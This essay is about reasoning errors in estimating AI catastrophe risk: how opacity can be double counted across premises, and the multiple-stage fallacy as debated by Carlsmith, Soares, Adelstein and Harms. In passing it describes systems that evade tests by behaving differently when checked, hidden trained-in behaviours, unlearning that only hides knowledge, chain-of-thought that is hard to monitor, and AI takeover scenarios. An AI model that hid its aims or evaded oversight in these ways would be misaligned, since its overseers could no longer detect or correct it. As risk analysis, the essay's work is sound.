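Deliberate searches for unnoticed failures would reveal more about what share of failures goes unnoticed than further publicized break-ins would. Anthropic has agreed to an investigation by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, for an initial eight weeks, but the investigation focuses on the four incidents already found. METR might still find other failures, because it can examine transcripts from outside the period of those incidents and Anthropic's employees are allowed to share confidential information with it.

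## When does counting opacity in both premises become double counting?

An AI system is opaque if people cannot tell from its internals or its behaviour what it is aiming at. Opacity makes alignment harder and also makes institutions more likely to fail, so an estimator may well cite it when judging each premise. The estimate should allow for both effects. Similarly, a drought can dry out a forest and empty the reservoir that firefighters use, and anyone estimating the chance of a disastrous fire should allow for both. Double counting means letting one fact or one uncertainty change an estimate more than once, and citing opacity in both premises can look like this even when each citation covers a different effect. Whether an estimator miscounts opacity depends on how they combine its effects, and some mistakes in combining them make the risk look too low.

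### How opacity enters both premises

Amodei describes both effects in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Developers who can't see why a model does what it does can't predict misaligned behaviour or rule it out. The same ignorance makes it hard to find definitive evidence of the danger, and therefore hard to win support for addressing it. People are left with theoretical arguments about deceptive AI, which Amodei says some find "thoroughly compelling and others laughably unconvincing".

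Carlsmith's 2021 report first discusses opacity as a reason alignment is difficult. Engineers make bridges and planes reliable partly by understanding the physics and designing each part to suit it. Machine-learning developers choose a system's size, structure and training process, then search for a version that performs well, but the result is still in many ways a black box. They can put off understanding a model because they don't need to understand it to train a bigger one or, plausibly, to sell it.

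Carlsmith appeals to the same ignorance again when discussing deployment and correction. People deciding whether to release a system they don't deeply understand will struggle to predict what it will do in situations that testing didn't cover. If the system is misaligned, they may also fail to notice this after releasing it.

Watching behaviour doesn't always make up for poor understanding, even with very simple programs. Carlsmith quotes an account of the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who was evolving digital organisms and wanted to limit how fast they multiplied. After each mutation, his program measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop replicating in the test environment. When Ofria randomized the test's inputs to make it harder to detect, they evolved to replicate faster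 only some of the time, so some still passed. Ofria had failed to control the organisms, and an inspector relying on the same test would have passed them.

Cappelen and colleagues picture their four routes to survival as slices of Swiss cheese, so humanity's prospects depend partly on whether the holes in one slice are independent of those in the others. They acknowledge that conflict between AI systems and people is a hole in both the alignment and oversight slices, and opacity is another. Oversight, as they describe it, relies on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI systems, to detect misaligned ones reliably. They also worry that a prominent current alignment method, in which people give a model's outputs a thumbs up or thumbs down, doesn't ensure that the model's goals carry over properly to new situations. Both alignment and oversight would be easier if people could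 inspect those goals directly.

Opacity might also make institutions more careful. Amodei points out that companies avoid using AI for some high-stakes work because they can't put limits on its errors, and that the law keeps it out of some mortgage assessments because lenders must be able to explain their decisions. If such caution were widespread, opacity could make institutional failure less likely, and multiplying the marginal probabilities would then overstate the risk. But a rule that keeps opaque models out of mortgage lending doesn't restrict the ones that write software. Opacity seems to weaken evidence in more settings than it prompts caution.

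### A hundred futures with a shared driver

A shared driver is a single underlying condition that changes the probability of both premises. Suppose powerful AI systems turn out to be opaque in half of 100 equally likely futures. In those futures, alignment is hard with probability 0.8 and institutions fail with probability 0.8. In the other half, where systems are transparent, each probability is 0.2. Suppose also that H and F are independent once we know whether systems are opaque. (These numbers are illustrative, as are all the probabilities in the rest of this section.)

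| | Hard, institutions fail | Hard, they cope | Not hard, institutions fail | Not hard, they cope | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque | 32 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 50 |
| Transparent | 2 | 8 | 8 | 32 | 50 |
| Total | 34 | 16 | 16 | 34 | 100 |

Alignment is hard in 50 futures and institutions fail in 50, so both marginal probabilities are 0.5. Both happen in 34 futures, which makes the joint probability 0.34 and P(F|H) 34/50, or 0.68. The averaging rule gives the same result:

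P(H and F) = (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8) + (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.34

Multiplying the marginals gives only 0.25. In this example, 40 of the 50 futures where alignment is hard are opaque, so learning that alignment is hard raises the probability of opacity from 0.5 to 0.8. That is a reason to expect institutions to do worse, even though hard alignment doesn't cause them to fail.

This calculation uses opacity to raise both H and F, and it is correct. The product of marginals is the one that double counts, as we can see by writing it out:

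(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) × (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.16 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.25

The 0.16 term covers futures in which systems are opaque in both premises. It should be 0.32, but the calculation multiplies by the 50% chance of opacity twice, once for each premise. The two 0.04 terms cover impossible futures, in which systems are opaque when we judge alignment and transparent when we judge institutions, or the reverse. The calculation therefore counts the uncertainty about opacity twice, which makes the estimate too low.

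Someone who has been warned about double counting might make an even larger error by allowing for opacity in the first premise but leaving it out of the second, judging institutions as if systems were transparent. That gives 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, less than a third of the right answer.

### Ways to miscount opacity

Many people already call AI systems black boxes, so it is easy to take opacity for granted. An estimator who does so will put both H and F at 0.8 and get 0.64, nearly twice the correct risk. The 0.64 is the probability of catastrophe *if* powerful AI systems are opaque. To get the overall risk, the estimator has to multiply it by the 0.5 chance of opacity, which gives 0.32, and add 0.02 for transparent futures, for a total of 0.34. Carlsmith doesn't take opacity for granted. In explaining the 40% for hard alignment, he notes that 50 years is a long time to make progress on understanding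 and controlling what AI systems aim at.

A less obvious mistake is to use P(F|O), the chance that institutions fail given opacity, in place of P(F|H), the chance that they fail given hard alignment. Suppose an estimator correctly puts the chance of hard alignment at 0.5. They think of opacity as the reason it might be hard, so they judge how institutions would cope with opaque systems and put the chance of failure at 0.8. Multiplying the two gives 0.40. But out of 100 possible futures, alignment is hard in 50, and in 10 of those it is hard for some other reason. Institutions fail in only 2 of those 10, while the estimate counts 8.

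This mistake matters more when opacity is unlikely. If its probability were 0.1 and the other numbers stayed the same, alignment would be hard in 26 futures out of 100, but only 8 of those would be opaque. The estimator would get 0.26 × 0.8, or about 0.21, when the true joint probability is 0.10.

Two premises can also state the same condition in different words. Suppose someone defines alignment as hard (H) if nobody can verify a system's aims before its release, and institutions as failing (F) if companies release systems whose aims nobody could verify. If companies would release such systems anyway, F is true exactly when H is. With each at 0.5, the joint probability is 0.5, but multiplying the marginals gives 0.25. Adding a third wording of the same condition, also at 0.5, would give 0.125. The chain rule avoids this error because it multiplies P(H) by P(F|H), which is 1 here.

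To check whether two premises are different, an estimator can try to describe a future in which alignment is hard but institutions cope, and one in which institutions fail although alignment isn't hard. The table has 16 of each. If both kinds seem impossible, the argument has only one premise.

### Using the same evidence twice

Amodei describes an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a fault and several others tried to identify it. More than one team succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Suppose researchers repeat this with a much more capable model and every team fails. Suppose also that this result is three times as likely if powerful systems will be opaque as if they won't, and that it bears on H and F only through opacity.

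The probability of opacity then rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the probability of hard alignment from 0.5 to 0.65. The joint probability becomes

(0.75 × 0.64) + (0.25 × 0.04) = 0.49

Dividing that by 0.65 gives a P(F|H) of about 0.75, up from 0.68. The finding has rightly changed both factors in the chain rule, because both depend on the probability of opacity.

Double counting happens if the estimator starts with this 0.75, which already reflects the finding, and raises it again because the finding also looks bad for regulators. Among hard futures, opaque ones outnumbered transparent ones 4 to 1 before the finding. The finding makes that 12 to 1, and counting it again makes it 36 to 1. P(F|H) then rises to about 0.78 and the joint probability to about 0.51.

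That error is small because nearly all the hard futures were already opaque. Leaving P(F|H) at 0.68 to avoid double counting produces a larger error. The estimate becomes 0.65 × 0.68, or about 0.44, which is 5 percentage points too low instead of 2 too high.

Evidence is probably easiest to re-use by accident when several people share the work. The alignment researchers and the regulation experts might both read about the failed audit and adjust their estimates, as they should. If the person who multiplies the two estimates has also read about it, they may then raise the result again.

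This table compares each mistaken answer with the correct one.

| Calculation | Result | Correct answer | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the marginals | 0.25 | 0.34 | Too low |
| Leave opacity out of the second premise | 0.10 | 0.34 | Too low |
| Assume opacity in both premises | 0.64 | 0.34 | Too high |
| Use P(F\|O) in place of P(F\|H) | 0.40 | 0.34 | Too high |
| Multiply one hurdle stated under two names | 0.25 | 0.50 | Too low |
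| Apply a worrying finding to P(F\|H) twice | 0.51 | 0.49 | Too high |
| Apply a worrying finding to P(H) but not P(F\|H) | 0.44 | 0.49 | Too low |

For a reassuring finding, the last two errors run the other way.

### Will powerful AI systems be opaque?

Research published in October and November 2026 suggests that today's AI systems are easier to interpret than most specialists had thought. Much of it concerns neurons, the units that make up a neural network. Individual neurons often seemed to respond to unrelated things. For example, a well-known neuron in an early image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded that networks mix unrelated concepts together, and that these had to be separated before anyone could study them.

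Nick Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was a misreading. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped establish the older view. According to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars have in common.

In preliminary audits of an open language model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, treating each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, researchers on a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by their most generous measure. Cammarata calls the new view a working hypothesis and says the exact share depends on choices such as how much weak activity to count.

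Other groups have found similar results with different methods. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) reports that a model's workings can be described as economically with its own neurons as with the separate models that researchers train to untangle it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron made the same contribution, the name "John", in two seemingly unrelated contexts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

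Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire wrote short descriptions of neurons and tested whether a second AI model, given only a neuron's description, could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text. It could with 95% accuracy, according to Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They also say that some neurons do mix unrelated things.

Opacity concerns a system's aims, and someone could know what each neuron does without knowing those. The most relevant results are therefore in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), where neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that further training had put into a model. Shone and Dunlap also tested methods for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge, and found that most appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A discovery like that could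 help with both premises, because it shows the developer that a fix hasn't worked and gives a regulator who sees the result grounds to act.

There are good reasons not to set opacity near zero either. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Larger models may also be harder to explain. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons per token (a word or part of one). Google's largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest, so explaining a single word of its output could involve many more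 parts.

Meanwhile, models' behaviour may be getting harder to interpret. Researchers often monitor models by reading the reasoning that models write out before answering. Lindsey (2026) warns in *Interpretability team priorities update* that this may catch fewer problems as models do more of their thinking internally. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Carlsmith raises the more basic difficulty that even if people understood a system's mechanisms, they might still be unable to predict an agent whose thinking was far more sophisticated than their own.

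The evidence about internals is encouraging, but the evidence about behaviour is not. Neither supports certainty, and someone who gives opacity a probability of 1 and updates consistently can never lower it, whatever the findings. Suppose someone who starts at 0.5 judges that the year's results, taken together, are twice as likely if powerful systems will be transparent. The probability of opacity falls to a third, P(H) to 0.4 and P(F|H) to 0.6, so the joint probability falls from 0.34 to 0.24. Lowering P(F|H) again for the same results would give 0.20, which is too low because it counts them twice. Someone who finds the evidence about internals and behaviour equally strong should stay at 0.34.

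### A test for shared drivers

An estimator who suspects that some condition affects both premises can name it, give it a probability, estimate both premises with and without it, and combine the results by the averaging rule. The condition has to describe the future that the estimate is about. "AI systems are opaque" could refer to today's models, but the estimator needs the probability that people will be unable to determine the aims of the systems that could cause a catastrophe.

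H and F may still be dependent once we know whether systems are opaque, as they were in the example of years needed and years secured. In that case, the estimator should replace P(F|O) with the chance that institutions fail when systems are opaque *and* alignment is hard, and do the same for transparent systems. If those two figures were 0.9 and 0.3, the joint probability would be

(0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.39

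Drivers can also depend on one another. Amodei, who describes a race between interpretability and AI capabilities, would bet strongly that interpretability will reliably diagnose problems in advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, but worries that AI is advancing too quickly to allow that much time. Faster progress therefore makes opacity more likely. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, and the chance of opacity is 0.7 if progress is fast and 0.3 if it is slow. The overall chance of opacity is still 0.5. If speed affects the two premises only through opacity, the joint probability is still 0.34, and an estimator who then raises it because progress might be fast has counted speed twice. If speed also gives governments less time to act, the estimator needs separate failure rates for fast and slow progress, and has to average over the four combinations of speed and opacity instead of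 just the two cases of opacity.

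## How does the multiple-stage fallacy bear on the error?

Using P(F) where a calculation needs P(F|H) is one of several mistakes that Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. People commit the fallacy when they split an outcome into stages, give each stage a probability, and multiply the probabilities to get a misleadingly low answer. Some of these mistakes can distort an estimate even when every probability in it is conditional, so an estimator who switches to P(F|H) may still be accused of the fallacy.

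### Trump's six stages

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to survive, from the crowded early campaign to a possible last effort by party leaders to stop him, and gave him a 50% chance at each. Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?* shows the calculation, in which 0.5 to the sixth power is 0.0156, a little under 2%.

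By March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. He still had to collect enough delegates and win the convention. Silver's estimate of 50% for each stage gave him a 25% chance of doing both, but prediction markets, where people bet on the result, put it at 74%. Yudkowsky thought that Silver had probably judged the last two stages by picturing Trump as he looked in 2015, and that he should have pictured a candidate who had already passed the first four.

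Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam (2016), in *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, also attribute the error to dependence between the stages. The strengths that help a candidate win one stage also help in the next, and winning brings momentum. They also point out that seventeen candidates were running and faced similar hurdles. If each had a 2% chance, the chances would add up to only about a third, although one of them had to win. Silver could reply that most of the others faced lower hurdles than Trump because party leaders had no plans to stop them. But an even split would have given each candidate about 6%, and Trump was ahead in the polls.

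The case is weaker evidence than it looks. Events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen. The 74% also reflected everything bettors had learned by March, including how Trump had won. In August, Silver needed an average over all the ways Trump might get through four stages, some of them much less convincing than what happened. The market price suggests that 25% was too low, but we can't get the right figure from it.

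Silver later wrote, in a passage quoted in *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), that 2% had been too low and that 10% or 15% would have been "entirely appropriate". A modest increase in the probability of each stage, from 50% to 70%, would have given him 12%, about what he was giving Trump by early January, according to Fortune (2016).

### Which parts of the fallacy concern dependence

Yudkowsky's main complaint is that people multiply unconditional probabilities, which is the error of multiplying P(H) by P(F). Using Silver's 2015 view of Trump to judge his chances after four victories is like using a general opinion of governments and companies to judge how they would act once alignment has turned out to be hard.

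Yudkowsky adds that people who know they should condition still don't change their expectations enough. A forecaster who watches Trump win four stages updates much more than one who only supposes that he will. Similarly, an estimator can write P(F|H), intend to condition on H, and still produce a number close to P(F). In the table of 100 futures, P(F) is 0.5 and P(F|H) is 0.8. An estimator who adjusts only halfway says 0.65 and reports a risk of 0.325 instead of 0.40. The label is correct and the answers may be coherent, so checking the calculation won't expose the mistake.

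The underestimate is worse in arguments with more stages, because each conditional probability that is set too low reduces the product further. Suppose the first of six stages has a probability of 0.5, and each later stage has a true conditional probability of 0.9, which the estimator puts at 0.7. The estimate is then 8% instead of 30%. With only one later stage, it would be 35% instead of 45%.

Yudkowsky's other complaints are unrelated to dependence. One is that people forget an outcome may have alternative routes, so some of the listed stages aren't necessary. The two-premise argument leaves out the 10 futures in which institutions fail although alignment isn't hard, and correcting P(F|H) can't add them.

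People also tend to give middling probabilities, particularly if they have read about overconfidence. In March 2016 the market price implied about a 90% chance that Trump would get enough delegates and an 80% chance that he would then win the convention. Yudkowsky says those figures would have sounded overconfident without a market to support them. The next table shows the results of habitually answering "50%". In the last column, each 50% is the chance that a step happens if none of the others has.

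| Number of steps | Chance if all must happen | Chance if any one is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 75% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 98.4% |

A sceptic who wants a low answer can therefore get one by listing more stages, but an argument with only two premises gives little scope for that. Giving each premise a middling probability of about 50% produces an estimate of about 25%. That is higher than many people's estimate of the risk, so a habit of middling answers could as easily raise the result as lower it. The habit also causes errors when the premises are independent. If H and F were independent and each deserved 0.9, a cautious forecaster who gave 0.7 to both would report 49% instead of 81%.

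### Soares's charge against Carlsmith

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares worries that Carlsmith's 5% comes mostly from trying to look reasonably uncertain about each step, which pushes the answer for n steps towards 1 in 2ⁿ. That is 1.6% for Carlsmith's six premises and 12.5% for the three-premise version in the appendix. Soares notes that 5% is strikingly close to the geometric mean of these two figures, 4.4%.

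One way to test such a charge is to divide a premise into parts, which shouldn't change the answer. If A means "B and C", then P(A) equals P(B) × P(C|B). So as an argument is split into more stages, the conditional probabilities have to rise towards 1. Soares makes this point and then tests himself. For the three-premise version he gives 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He guesses that he will get a lower number from the six-premise version, and he does, giving 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. He takes the gap as a sign that he hasn't fully allowed for the fallacy either.

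Carlsmith does better on this test, since both versions of his estimate give about 5%. If the result were low because he had multiplied many middling numbers, the shorter version should have come out higher. But the test isn't conclusive. Soares suspects that Carlsmith wrote the appendix partly in response to this criticism of a draft, and somebody who knows that two answers ought to match can make them match. Both could also be too low by the same amount.

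Carlsmith acknowledges in his report that arguments of this kind tend to give low answers. Soares says that Carlsmith calls his estimates lower bounds, but thinks he treats them as closer to the truth than they are. Carlsmith replies that the premises might miss two kinds of catastrophe. In one, the incentives to build dangerous systems are weaker than the argument supposes, and in the other, alignment is easy "but we mess up anyway". He doubts that such cases make up close to half of the risk. If he is right, adding them to 5.1% gives a total below 10.2%.

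The appendix also restates the argument using the probability of safety at each step. Soares thinks this doesn't help, because humanity still survives if any one premise fails, so middling answers push the estimate of survival towards the high figures in the last column of the table. He wants a list of things that survival *requires*, and gives an example with three: at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy technical problem (75%), and a research culture that works on alignment seriously and competently (60%). Multiplying these gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares says these aren't his real numbers. The example shows that someone who tries to sound uncertain can arrive at a 5% or a 77.5% risk of catastrophe, depending on whether catastrophe or survival is the outcome that requires every condition to hold.

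Every future ends in catastrophe or survival. If each outcome required everything on its list, every future would satisfy one list or the other, and the two probabilities would add up to at least 100%. They add up to 27.5%, so at least one list must contain something unnecessary, or some of the numbers are too low. Carlsmith blames the survival list, since humanity might survive even if not all three of its conditions hold.

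Carlsmith also objects that some claims really are conjunctive. His example is a prediction that next New Year's Day, shortly after you win the lottery, you will be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. Anyone estimating the probability of that should break it into parts and multiply. Even here he sees some dependence, because if you did win the lottery just before New Year, you should start to wonder what else the predictor knows. Carlsmith thinks the skill lies in finding the stages a claim really has, without adding more. On his view, the case for catastrophe needs about three separate claims: that advanced AI arrives, that alignment is a real problem, and that humanity fails to deal with it. Soares agreed that some arguments are conjunctive, but he thought that avoiding the fallacy takes considerable skill at pushing conditional probabilities towards the extremes, and he saw no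 sign of that skill in Carlsmith's numbers.

### Kaufman's defence of multiplying

Yudkowsky most harshly criticized Jeff Kaufman, who had used a long list of stages to estimate how likely cryonics was to work. Cryonics is freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Yudkowsky called the estimate an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy.

Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that his probabilities were conditional and that he had said so in a footnote. For instance, his probability that his cryonics organization would go out of business covered only futures in which society hadn't collapsed first. He had also considered what the earlier stages implied for later ones. He thought running a simulated copy of him was unlikely to be too expensive, because a world capable of making the copy would probably have very cheap computers.

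Kaufman conceded that updating too little on imagined stages is a weakness of the method and a reason to take its results less seriously. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post gave an example. Kaufman's numbers implied a chance of roughly 3% that freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, there would probably be a reason, perhaps that cryonics had become a large, successful industry. That would also make it more likely that somebody developed a way to revive people, so the industry's success would be a shared driver of both outcomes. Nobody can search for explanations like this at each of the about 30 probabilities on Kaufman's list, but an estimator with two premises has to do it only once.

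Kaufman also defended the method in general. Businesses use it to predict what share of potential customers will buy, by estimating the share that gets through each step and multiplying those shares. He says this works much better than guessing the overall figure. But the comparison makes estimates of AI risk look more reliable than they are. A shop can measure a conditional probability by counting how many people at the checkout go on to pay, because only people who got through the earlier steps are there. Nobody has a similar count for worlds in which alignment turned out to be hard.

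He asked for more examples, of both success and failure, before anyone called the method a fallacy. Someone who had made predictions for the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting competition, had already given one in a discussion of the post, recalling that its top forecasters broke questions into stages all the time.

The chain rule holds for any number of stages, however strongly they depend on one another. A staged estimate can therefore go wrong only if one of the probabilities is wrong, or if somebody mistakes the product for the probability of an outcome that could also happen in other ways. A critic who accuses an estimate of the multiple-stage fallacy has to say which of these errors occurred, and where.

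### The dispute over a 2.6% risk

Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. In his review, *Against "If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies"*, Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, puts the risk of extinction from misaligned AI at 2.6%, which he still calls insanely high. He reaches that figure by listing five ways humanity might escape and estimating the probability of each on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed.

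| Way of escaping | Chance that it works | Chance that nothing has worked so far |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training aligns them by default | 70% | 27% |
| More sophisticated methods align them | 70% | 8.1% |
| People see near misses and shut the AI down | 60% | 3.2% |
| The AI is unable to kill or disempower everyone | 20% | 2.6% |

The second and third rows are about how difficult alignment is, and together they give a 9% chance that alignment fails if anyone builds such systems. The fourth row is about institutions, and its 40% chance of failure serves as P(F|H).

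Adelstein knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and denied committing it, since he was explicitly conditioning on the failure of the earlier escapes. He also thought his case differed from Silver's because Trump was very likely to pass the later stages once he had passed the early ones, whereas misaligned AI and an absence of warnings don't come close to guaranteeing that everyone dies. He pointed out that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply the many probabilities an argument needs.

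Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* that telling yourself you have conditioned doesn't mean you have. His best evidence is Adelstein's reasoning for the third row, which supposes that ordinary training has already failed to align the AI. Adelstein's grounds for optimism in that row include developers' ability to shape an AI's drives through reinforcement learning and to train it in many environments. Harms thinks this counts the same hope twice. He suggests merging the two rows, which on Adelstein's figures would give a 91% chance that alignment succeeds. The arithmetic would stay the same, but Adelstein would have to defend the 91% directly.

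Harms finds a similar mistake in the last row. Adelstein suggests that an AI might be unable to kill everyone because it would need to run experiments that it couldn't hide. But the estimate in that row is conditional on nobody having managed to stop the AI in response to alarming behaviour, so Harms asks why it would matter if people saw the experiments.

A commenter on Harms's post objected that he had read the second row too narrowly. Harms had criticized reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give responses that people rate highly. The commenter thought Adelstein was using "RLHF" as shorthand for current alignment methods in general. Harms accepted this and added a note that much of the section might fail. The correction weakens his criticism of that row's 70%, but it makes the double counting worse. If the second row covers all current methods, the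 third row can include only new methods or greatly improved versions of old ones, but several of the methods Adelstein lists there already exist.

### What the shutdown figure contributes

The 60% chance of a shutdown is where alignment difficulty and institutional failure meet. It applies to a world in which ordinary training and more sophisticated methods have both failed. They might have failed because the faults were hard to see or because developers were in a hurry, and either would make a timely shutdown less likely. If the chance were 20% instead, the total would be

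0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 5.2%

which is twice Adelstein's figure.

Harms argues for something like this by listing what a shutdown requires. The AI has to be frightening, and people have to notice, band together against it, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. He borrows a line from Adelstein's own review to point out that five steps at 80% each multiply to about one in three. That would put the total risk at 4.4%.

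But Harms is now doing what he accuses Adelstein of. His five steps are strongly dependent. People who have noticed a frightening AI are more likely to unite against it, and a world that has united and won is more likely to keep a ban in place. If the first step has a probability of 80% and each later one has a probability of 95% given those before it, a shutdown has a 65% chance, slightly more than Adelstein gave it. (Harms may have meant the calculation mainly as a joke at Adelstein's expense.)

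The shutdown figure also has limited influence, since Adelstein's total would rise only to 6.5% even if a shutdown were certain to fail. The 9% chance that alignment fails does more to keep the estimate low. If the more sophisticated methods had a 40% chance of working instead of 70%, and a shutdown had a 20% chance of succeeding, the total would be 10.4%. Harms regards Adelstein's faith in current training as their hardest disagreement to resolve, and no rule about conditioning will settle it.

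Harms would replace the five rows with two questions, whether anyone builds superintelligence and whether things turn out fine if they do. A ban prompted by a warning would count under the first. On Adelstein's numbers, the chance of catastrophe if somebody builds it is 2.9% (2.6% divided by 0.9). Harms thinks anyone who puts that figure below 5% is overconfident or uninformed. Changing only the institutional row, to a 20% chance of shutdown, would raise it to 5.8%, above his threshold, though he is far more pessimistic himself.

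Harms also complains that the estimate leaves out some routes to catastrophe. Adelstein's 2.6% covers only misaligned AI, and he gives a separate 8% for people misusing AI, about three times as much. Harms adds that AI could gradually outcompete humanity without any takeover, and that a single rogue system could hold humanity hostage even if most others are aligned.

Adelstein defended the 2.6% again in Doom Debates' *His P(Doom) Is Only 2.6%*, a debate released on 10 February 2026, in which the host challenged it as a possible case of the fallacy. In a comment on Harms's post, the host admitted that he had warned Adelstein about the fallacy but had failed to identify what was wrong with the stages. Harms did better because he went through the reasons for each number.

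### When the same mistake raises the risk

The multiple-stage fallacy gives no guidance on how far to raise a conditional probability that seems too low. Silver's forecast would have been 12% with 70% at each stage, and 41% if all six stages had matched the average the market implied for the last two. Both corrections allow for dependence. Scientific American also notes that success at one stage can *reduce* the odds at the next. In the AI case, visible difficulty with alignment would make institutional failure less likely if institutions responded to it strongly enough.

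Staged reasoning can also exaggerate danger. Harms imagines someone who asks whether humanity will survive superintelligence in 2026, then in 2027 given that it survived 2026, and so on for a hundred years. Knowing nothing in particular about 2093, they give that year a 99% chance of survival, and they do the same for every other year. Multiplied together, these estimates imply a 63% chance that AI kills everyone.

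But decades of survival would be evidence that the AI was safe. Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence has a 50% chance of being harmless and a 50% chance of carrying a 2% risk of extinction every year. The risk in the first year is 1%, as before. The longer humanity survives, the more likely it is that the AI is harmless, and by the hundredth year the risk has fallen to about 0.24%. The total risk over the century is 43%. Keeping the figure at 1% every year ignores the evidence from surviving the earlier years, which is Silver's mistake with the outcomes reversed.

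A long list of separate routes to catastrophe can mislead in much the same way. Six routes at 50% each make catastrophe seem almost certain, but if several of them depend on the same underlying failure, treating them as independent counts that failure several times.

### Bounds from both sides

In a commentary on Cappelen and colleagues' four routes to survival, the philosopher Leonard Dung proposes estimating the risk from both directions. An argument like Carlsmith's describes one way AI could destroy humanity. The probability of that happening is a lower bound on the risk, because there may be other ways that nobody has thought of. Cappelen and colleagues calculate the chance that every route to survival they identify fails, which is an upper bound because they may have missed some routes.

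Dung suggests they may have missed a story in which many superhuman AI systems exist, most of them misaligned, but none can take over because the others would stop it. Cappelen and colleagues would count this as oversight, but humans might not be overseeing anything. Dung doesn't think a catch-all category for "any other way of surviving" would help, since nobody can estimate the probability of scenarios they haven't imagined. He would rather people think up many concrete stories on both sides, which would gradually narrow the range. If the lower bound ever exceeded the upper bound, at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

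The bounds are only as accurate as the conditional probabilities behind them. Missing survival stories make the upper bound too high, as Dung says, but middling probabilities make it too low. Four survival stories at 50% each give a 6.25% risk of catastrophe, and adding a fifth at 50% would halve it. Assuming independence can also make the bound too low. In the table of 100 futures, humanity escapes this kind of catastrophe if alignment isn't hard or if institutions cope. Multiplying the marginal probabilities that these conditions fail gives a supposed upper bound of 0.25, but the true probability of catastrophe is 0.40.

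Dung's comparison could expose that mistake. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that the same person considers one specific destruction story, in which alignment is hard and the dangerous faults stay hidden until it is too late. They judge that faults would stay hidden in 30 of the 50 hard futures, and that institutions would fail in 27 of those 30. That story alone has a probability of 0.27, already more than the supposed upper bound of 0.25. The conflict appears because the estimator has to think about how institutions would perform in the hard futures to judge the specific story, but not to multiply the marginals. The comparison works only if both bounds come from one person and cover the same outcome and period.

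## What evidence is there that people underestimate dependence?

Yudkowsky says that when people suppose an earlier stage has happened, they don't change their expectations about later ones enough, but his main example was one forecast about Donald Trump. For AI risk, the only relevant numbers come from a dozen reviewers of Carlsmith's report and an informal survey of 42 people. From these, it seems that ignoring dependence can nearly halve an estimate, but they don't measure how often estimators ignore it. There are many more laboratory experiments on how people judge the probability of two events happening together. Their best-known result is that people usually overestimate this probability, which is the opposite error.

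### Carlsmith's reviewers

The reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave their own probabilities for its premises, and their overall estimates of catastrophe by 2070 ran from 0.00002% to more than 77%. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a LessWrong post, examines whether reviewers who gave a high probability to one premise also gave high probabilities to the others. The correlation was positive for 13 of the 15 pairs among the six premises. For example, reviewers who thought alignment was likely to be hard also tended to think that misaligned AI would permanently disempower humanity, and those who expected strong incentives to build dangerous systems also tended to expect high-impact failures. The first of these pairs is close to H and F.

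If the 15 correlations were independent and each was equally likely to be positive or negative, at least 13 would be positive 0.4% of the time. The author says we should trust this "almost not at all", and gives reasons in footnotes. The correlations aren't independent, because the same few people supplied all of them, and one reviewer who is pessimistic about everything raises all 15. The author also wonders whether they would have reported the result if it had come out the other way.

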